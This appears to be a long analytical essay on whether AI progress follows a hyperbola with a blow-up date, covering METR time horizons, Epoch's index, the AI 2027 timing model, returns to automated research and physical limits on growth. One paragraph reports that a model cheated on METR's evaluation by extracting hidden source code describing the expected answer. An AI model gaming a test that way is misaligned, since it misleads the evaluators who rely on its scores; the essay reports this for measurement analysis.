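The horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

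For example, suppose the longest tasks take eight hours, there are 20 of them, and b = 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about 13, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 16. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about three solved tasks, so a few broken tasks or lucky guesses could hide a real doubling or create a false one.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. If the share of cheating changes from one model to the next, the doubling time will also change, regardless of the models' ability.

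METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Strictly, exponential improvement would mean the doubling time is no longer shrinking, but journalists often use "exponential" for any fast growth.

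The same update reported much weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A pole in the horizon for software tasks would therefore not imply a pole in everything a researcher does.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizon with records of how AI companies use their own models. He finds that AI can handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

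A constant gap of that size would not change a blow-up date, since both measures would have the same doubling time. Naam's second finding is more relevant. He reports that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. But five months is a short record, and researchers probably give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the success rate and make progress look slower.

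### Epoch's index

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that never took the same tests. It found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, about 90% faster than before. From September 2024 to September 2026, the best score rose 14 points a year. A single change of pace in 2024 fits these rates better than continued acceleration, which should have made the second rate higher.

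That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the choice of models can matter a lot. The leading score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lines between these four OpenAI models rise by about 9.5, 11.5 and 16 points a year, which looks like continuing acceleration. Epoch's trends deserve more weight because they use many more models.

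A straight line on this index also means something different from a straight line in Pedersen's charts. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Before April 2024, when the index rose just under eight points a year, the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months. By this rule, both measures show two exponential stretches with a break in 2024 and no pole. They are not independent evidence, though, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

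### An S-curve through the same data

According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a reply to METR's original 2025 study, METR tried fitting a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to its data, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who wrote the reply, think that METR dismissed another alternative to the exponential too quickly.

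They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, five months before the last data point. They wanted to show that the same data could support either continued exponential growth or an approaching plateau, and they do not present the fit as a forecast.

The S-curve's average squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted the logarithms. In Ge and colleagues' fit, a 10% miss on a 100-minute horizon adds 10,000 times as much squared error as a 10% miss on a one-minute horizon. The latest few models therefore almost determine the S-curve, while METR's fit gives each model about equal weight.

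One of their own results shows how misleading the comparison can be. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if one of its terms is close to zero. Yet its squared error is 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simpler curve. A more flexible model can do this much worse only if it was fitted to something else, and theirs was fitted to the success rates on individual tasks.

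Later models allow a better test, which the simple S-curve fails. A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, has a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January figures, so the ceiling should be about seven hours at most. But Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours within a year of the inflection date, and METR's change of tasks is too small to explain the difference.

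Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for "reasoning", the step-by-step working that companies began to train into models in 2024. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Growth should slow after the second date unless somebody finds a new technique. Epoch's index shows no slowdown up to September, but three months of data are not enough to rule one out.

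### Doublings that each take 10% less time

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a model of the timing to go with it. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes time d, all of them together take

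d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The table shows the results for a first doubling of four months and different rates of shortening.

| Each doubling is shorter by | ε | Time to the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Never |
| 5% | 0.07 | 80 months |
| 10% | 0.15 | 40 months |
| 20% | 0.32 | 20 months |

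The percentage by which each doubling time shrinks would be very hard to measure in time to use it. The first three doublings take 10.8 months if each is 10% shorter than the last and 11.4 months if each is 5% shorter. This difference of about 17 days moves the pole by more than three years. METR's correction in March moved some models by more than 17 days.

The main argument for shrinking doubling times was that the horizon must become infinite if AI ever gets better than people at tasks of every length. A second suggestion was that a system able to do one-month projects may need few new skills for two-month projects. The first argument is sound, but it concerns the unit of measurement. As with the machine whose error rate falls to zero, the infinite value means only that the AI no longer fails more often on longer tasks. The argument gives a reason to expect a pole at some point, but it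 doesn't support the choice of 10%.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. He argued that the shrinking doublings had little support in either theory or data, and that the forecast barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. The arithmetic bears him out on the second point. Suppose the aim is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the first doubling takes four months:

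| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 seconds | 84 months | 36 months |

Starting a thousand times lower means ten more doublings. These take 40 months at a constant pace but only eight if each doubling is faster than the last, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each is very short. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed percentage, when it should depend on the data.

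The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected their model, but they still expected doublings to get shorter. In December 2025 they replaced it with a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### Returns to automated research

The *AI 2027* model simply assumes that doubling times shrink. Economists' models derive it from the idea-production equation, where there is a pole if the returns ratio r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used published estimates of its parameters to calculate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research. Their calculation has four steps:

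1. They average the central estimates for three fields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39.
2. With that ε, every doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long.
3. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast better software currently reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Nine doublings then take about 17 months.

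By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The infinitely many remaining doublings would all occur within another two months. Chan and colleagues do not expect that to happen. They point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

The calculation also gives no calendar date, because the 17 months start when AI can do all the research, and nobody knows when that will be.

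The estimated λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. One explanation is that computing power grew along with the workforce, so gains from bigger computers were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem and say that it makes estimates of r too high.

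Even if r is right, the date also depends on λ and β separately, since ε = β(r − 1). If r is still 1.39 but λ is exactly 1, then β is 0.72 and ε falls to 0.28. All the doublings together then take nearly 26 months instead of 19, which moves the date back by more than half a year.

The range for r is wide. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals:

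- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

The first two include values below 1, where there is no pole. The third lies entirely above 1, but all three have the same weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses work in neighbouring fields and ideas that pass from universities to companies. They concluded that experiments would help more than further analysis of the historical record.

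Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to how the equation counts researchers, because in the standard model enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do.

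The model blows up only if efficiency and capability both improve quickly. Without gains in capability, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and the model has a pole only if both ratios are above 1.

| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95% interval |
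|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

He calculated the capability figure partly from METR's time horizons, so their problems affect it too. Efficiency matters more than capability because it was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. The model blew up in 49% of the simulations. It never blew up in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

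A ratio of 1.07 would also mean a much later pole. With β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the wait would be almost eight years instead of 19 months. Both papers have central estimates of r above 1, so they could both describe an explosion as plausible even though their models imply very different waits.

Neither figure allows for the time each round of improvement takes. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more. By Ord's theorem, there is no pole unless the rounds shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite. Chan and colleagues also cite a study of the computing power needed for research experiments. Its data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

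### Is AI speeding up its own development?

By late 2026, AI was doing a large part of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. These shares measure how widely researchers use AI, but not how much faster research is going, because the researchers may have moved on to whatever step is now the slowest.

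Between August and October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

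Outsiders cannot check that last figure. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

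The acceleration has other possible explanations. METR itself mentioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

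The result also depends on which models are in the series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times. The comparison is fair only if the older models are also dated by when Anthropic had them working internally. If they are dated by release, the newest models will appear too early relative to the rest, and progress will seem to speed up at the end.

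Suppose the speed-up is real and AI caused most of it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will take over all AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that. The first conclusion brings forward the start of Chan and colleagues' 17 months. Only the second bears on whether r is above 1.

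The report weakens one argument against a high r. Some economists had expected that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel most of the benefit of extra research labour, but, as Davidson points out, a doubling of the pace is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view. The shortage could still appear later, when AI has multiplied research labour much further.

If progress followed a hyperbola, its growth rate would be inversely proportional to the time left before the pole, so the rate would double when that time halved, whatever the value of ε. If the pace rose smoothly to twice its old level between October 2025 and October 2026, the pole would therefore come twelve months later, in October 2027. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put it between April 2027 (for 3 times) and early 2030 (for 1.3 times).

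METR made no such calculation, and what is known about the data suggests a different shape. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. That is a piecewise exponential with one break, like the 2024 break in Epoch's index. Two growth rates are too few to establish a smooth acceleration, even if there is one. In Li and colleagues' idealised test, an observer who saw every improvement would still need 30 of them if each added 10%.

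The two curves should soon be easy to tell apart. If the pole were in October 2027, Anthropic's pace would have to reach four times its old level by April 2027 and eight times by July, whereas after a single break it would stay at about twice that level.

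## What a blow-up date would and would not tell us

Nobody has found a hyperbola that fits a technology's record well, outperforms rival models and has a blow-up date with an error of only a year. Such a fit would show that the technology must stop following the curve by that date. We would still need to find out why it stops, how long before the date it does so and how the technology grows afterwards.

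Many writers expect more from the date than this, because physics has points where a quantity heads for infinity and something dramatic does happen.

### Critical points in physics

Iron loses its magnetism at about 770 °C. An experimenter can approach this critical temperature, Tc, by turning a heater up or down, which makes temperature the control parameter. Just above Tc, iron's response to a weak outside field follows the power law from the first section:

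response ∝ (T − Tc)^(−γ)

Physicists call γ a critical exponent. In the Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet, γ is about 1.24 in three dimensions, so halving the distance to Tc makes the response 2.4 times as strong. Fluids have the same exponent near the critical point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, because critical exponents depend on general features such as the number of dimensions and hardly at all on the material.

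The response never becomes infinite. As the temperature nears Tc, atoms influence one another over longer distances. Once this distance, the correlation length, is as large as the sample, it can't grow further, and the response levels off in a rounded peak. In the Ising model, a sample ten times as wide follows the power law until its temperature is about 39 times closer to Tc. Physicists can therefore work out in advance where the power law will fail.

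### Growth as a phase transition

Some people propose treating technological growth in the same way, with the date in place of the temperature and tc in place of Tc. Knowledge, the amount of technology and the interdependence of people who live far apart should then all grow as powers of the time left. Interdependence corresponds to the correlation length. Supporters would find a measure for each, fit the exponent and calculate tc. They do not expect anything to become infinite, since humanity is a finite system too.

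Nagy and colleagues have a simpler argument for expecting a regime change. A hyperbola cannot continue past the date at which it becomes infinite, so a trend that follows one is unsustainable. They see this as consistent with the idea of the singularity as a point beyond which nobody can predict anything.

The argument is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. An exponential cannot continue forever either. The pole adds a date by which growth must leave the curve, however high the limit on growth is. But the "regime change" that has to happen by then could be unremarkable. World population left its hyperbola when its growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, and it took demographers to notice.

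Comparing this change to a phase transition makes it sound bigger than it is, and the comparison has several problems. An experimenter can hold a piece of iron one degree above Tc for a week and its response will stay the same, but nobody can hold the date fixed. The critical temperature is also the same for every pure sample of iron, whereas tc depends on where growth starts. If the invented technology had been twice as good in 2000, its pole would come about two years earlier. In the growth equation, the growth rate depends on the level of the technology, not on the date.

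Physicists can also measure many samples on both sides of Tc, at distances from it that differ by several powers of ten. For information technology we have only one historical record, all of it from before any critical date. Between 1960 and 2000, the invented technology's distance from its pole only halves, from 80 years to 40.

Even a perfect power law would not establish a phase transition. The machine whose errors fell to zero produced a perfect hyperbola without undergoing a phase transition. Some phase transitions also happen without any quantity growing towards infinity first, as when ice melts. Water can even stay liquid well below its freezing point until the first crystal forms, so we may know that temperature exactly and still not know when the water will freeze.

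Johansen and Sornette explained the slowdown in population growth as rounding near the critical point. The analogy still fails, because the size of a magnetic sample determines how wide its rounded region is, and nobody has a similar rule for populations or computers.

Bellina and colleagues distinguish two readings of a pole in this literature. Some authors take it as a sign that growth will soon slow down, others as a sign of a coming transition to something new. Bellina and colleagues object to the first reading because the equations leave out whatever would cause the slowdown, which makes the date "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration". They consider the second closer to philosophical speculation. They also mention that the pole fitted to world output fell in 2005, close to the 2008 financial crisis, but call this a coincidence. Counting a crisis three years after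 the date as the predicted change would be too loose a test, because almost any decade would contain an event that qualifies.

### A ceiling comes before the pole

A technology with a finite ceiling reaches it before the pole, and how long before depends on ε. If M is the ceiling divided by today's level, the power law gives

time left at the ceiling = time left today × M^(−ε)

The invented technology has an ε of 0.072 and is 40 years from its pole in 2000. If its ceiling is 1,000 times its 2000 level, it reaches that ceiling after about 16 years, 24 years before the pole. To come within one year of the pole, it would have to improve by a factor of about 10^22. The table compares it with two technologies that also have 40 years left but accelerate more sharply.

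| Ceiling above the starting level | Time left, ε = 0.072 | Time left, ε = 0.39 | Time left, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 24 years | 2.7 years | 15 days |
| 1 million times | 15 years | 2 months | 21 minutes |
| 1 billion times | 9 years | 4.5 days | 1.3 seconds |

At ε = 1, a ceiling of 1,000 takes effect only in the last thousandth of the interval, so the blow-up date is an excellent estimate of when growth will stop, but at ε = 0.072 it is a poor one. Information technology seems to be closer to the second case, because its acceleration over the twentieth century was so gentle that people have disputed whether it existed.

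These figures assume that growth continues at full speed until it hits the ceiling. More realistically, it would slow down on the way, as in Ord's damped hyperbola. If A* is the ceiling, a simple version is

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε) × (1 − A/A*)

The growth rate is then highest when A is ε/(1+ε) of the ceiling, which is half the ceiling at ε = 1 but only 7% of it at ε = 0.072. With a ceiling of 1,000, the invented technology's growth rate peaks after about 11 years, at 26% above its value in 2000. It then starts to fall, 29 years before the pole, although the technology can still improve fifteenfold.

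### How high the real ceilings are

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, roughly the specification of Nvidia's H100, uses about 240 million times that much energy per operation. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips could become about 240,000 times as efficient before they reached the limit. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy than this limit, though nobody knows how to build a practical one.

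Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A computer takes an elementary step when its physical state changes into one that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. According to Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, this takes at least

h / (4E)

where h is Planck's constant and E is the average energy of the system above its lowest possible state. A second limit has the same form but uses the spread of the energy instead of its average, and the longer of the two times applies. Levitin and Toffoli proved that a system can come as close to this combined limit as one likes, but can reach it exactly only if the two energies are equal. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the subject, describes the result as the ultimate limit for systems whose energy function does not change over time.

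One joule of energy allows about 6 × 10^33 steps a second. A kilogram of matter, converted entirely to energy by E = mc², would allow about 5 × 10^50. The fastest supercomputer of November 2025, which weighed far more than a kilogram, performed 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second.

*The Information Catastrophe* (Vopson, 2020) estimated when data would reach physical limits. Starting from 7.3 × 10^21 new bits a year, Vopson calculated when the total number of bits would match the number of atoms on Earth, about 10^50. He also assumed that writing a bit uses at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, and calculated when writing new bits would require as much power as people use today, 18.5 trillion watts.

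| Yearly growth of new data | As many bits as atoms on Earth | All of today's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 years | 4,500 years |
| 5% | 1,200 years | 918 years |
| 20% | 340 years | 246 years |
| 50% | 150 years | 110 years |

Vopson calls the first of these events a singularity, but like Gillings and colleagues' crossover with DNA, it involves no pole. He accepts that growth could level off before then. He also estimates that at 20% growth, bits will make up half the Earth's mass in about 500 years. This estimate depends on his hypothesis that stored information has mass, which he says has not yet been verified experimentally.

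His power limit assumes that writing data takes only Landauer's minimum energy, so it allows far more data than real equipment could write. At that minimum, writing all the data in his starting estimate would take less than a millionth of a watt. The starting estimate comes from a 2012 book. IDC's figure for 2020 was about 70 times higher, and using it instead makes the dates 23 years earlier at 20% growth.

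Errors in the limit also have little effect on the date. History of Information's *Melvin Vopson Predicts "The Information Catastrophe" around the Year 2350 or 2500* reproduces the abstract of the published version, which overstates the world's power consumption a thousandfold and puts the limit about 300 years away instead of 250. With exponential growth at this rate, a thousandfold error in the limit moves the date by only 38 years.

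The next table shows how close to the pole each limit would take effect if the limited quantity followed the invented technology's curve, with the pole now 40 years away. None of these quantities is known to follow that curve, but the table gives a sense of scale.

| Limit | Room above the present level | Time left before the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation, with 1,000 bits erased each time | 240,000 times | 16 years |
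| Today's world power, spent on writing data at the minimum energy | 3 × 10^19 times | 1.6 years |
| One new bit a year for every atom on Earth | 10^28 times | 4.5 months |
| Quantum speed limit for one kilogram of matter | 3 × 10^32 times | 2 months |

Even the most generous limit would stop the growth before the blow-up date, and practical limits would probably stop it much earlier. Nagy and colleagues cite Jurvetson's 2004 remark that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that pace, a factory that costs 3 billion dollars today would cost 300 billion after 20 years and 31 trillion after 40, which is about what the United States produces in a year. Investors would give up long before that, and chips would stop improving because the next factory would be unprofitable, even if physics still allowed better chips.

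Ord lists several ceilings of this intermediate kind for AI. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what other methods could do with the same chips. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially things people know but cannot put into words. An AI that improves itself could run into any of these ceilings and stop well below the limits of intelligence. We cannot tell from past growth which one it would meet first.

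### Human-level AI is a separate event

The blow-up date has no fixed relation to the date when machines will match humans, though people often treat it as a forecast of that. Suppose that human-level AI needs computers 10,000 times as good as the invented technology was in 2000. The hyperbola reaches that level in 2019, about 21 years before its pole. An exponential that keeps doubling every two years, which has no pole, reaches it in 2026. The two dates are seven years apart, and the date of the pole is wrong as a forecast of human-level AI in both cases.

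With a ceiling of 1,000 times the level in the year 2000, the same computers are never built. Human-level AI could still come after 2040, or even before 2019, if someone found a method that needed less computing power. The computing power required is a guess, and it falls whenever software improves.

A pole in a measure of AI ability would not settle the matter either. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite for a system that still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job. Another system might also solve much harder computer tasks than this one, with far less computing power.

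### Plateau, slowdown or restart

Suppose the invented technology follows its hyperbola perfectly until late 2015, when it is 1,000 times as good as in 2000. The table gives four ways it could continue.

| After 2015 | Level in 2040, relative to 2000 | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| It stops improving | 1,000 | None |
| It doubles every four years | 67,000 | None |
| It keeps the growth rate it had in 2015 | 1 billion | None |
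| A new technology starts again with a doubling time of two years and the same ε | 430 million | Late 2055 |

All four continuations agree exactly with every measurement up to 2015, so the fit gives them the same likelihood, but their outcomes for 2040 differ by a factor of a million. More data from before 2015 would improve the estimate of the old pole but would not help anyone choose between the continuations.

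The outcomes can also follow one another. Ord considers a sequence in which human research first produces steady exponential growth. Growth then speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles into a faster exponential once the generation time can't fall further, and then levels off. A hyperbola might fit the second phase closely, but its pole would not mark the beginning or end of any phase.

The limits on growth can also change. Lahoz-Beltra expected a lack of electricity to stop the internet's growth in about 2062 unless a new kind of computer arrived first. He seems to have miscalculated the date, because his figures allow five or six doublings, which at one every two years would have ended around 2025. Growth didn't stop then, mainly because equipment became more efficient.

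The best-developed model of repeated restarts comes from the study of cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, found that many features of a city grow as a power β of its population N. In American cities, β was 1.27 for patents, so a city twice as large had about 2.4 times as many. It was 1.12 for wages and below 1 for roads and cables, because people in large cities share them more efficiently.

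Their growth model assumes that a city spends its resources on maintaining its present population and on adding to it:

Y₀ N^β = R N + E dN/dt

Y₀ sets how much the city produces, R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person for a year, and E is the amount needed to add one. If β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all that the city produces and the population levels off. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than maintenance requires, growth approaches the power law with ε = β − 1 and has a pole.

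Resources are limited, so the city never reaches the pole. In the model, it stagnates and then collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants and starts a new curve with a later pole. In the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Growth innovation economies of scale and the pace of life*, Geoffrey West, one of the physicists behind the model, gives iron, the Industrial Revolution and the computer as examples of innovations that "reset the clock".

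But each cycle has to be shorter than the last, because the time to the pole falls as N^(1−β). Bettencourt and colleagues estimate this time at roughly 50 years for a city of one million people. With β = 1.09, the value that fitted New York, it is 41 years for a city of ten million. If every cycle multiplied the population by ten, the cycles would last 50, 41, 33 years and so on, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 267 years. The restarts would then postpone the pole but not remove it, and major innovations would have to come ever faster.

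The model gives a deadline for the next innovation but no reason why it should arrive in time, since innovation enters only when the modeller changes the constants. The evidence for the cycles is also thin, consisting mainly of New York's growth rate, which shows shorter and shorter bursts of acceleration with brief slowdowns between them. Immigration could produce such bursts without any change in how the city uses its resources. But if the pattern is real, an analyst who fitted a hyperbola during any one of the bursts would have found a good fit with a blow-up date, and New York would have kept growing past that date.
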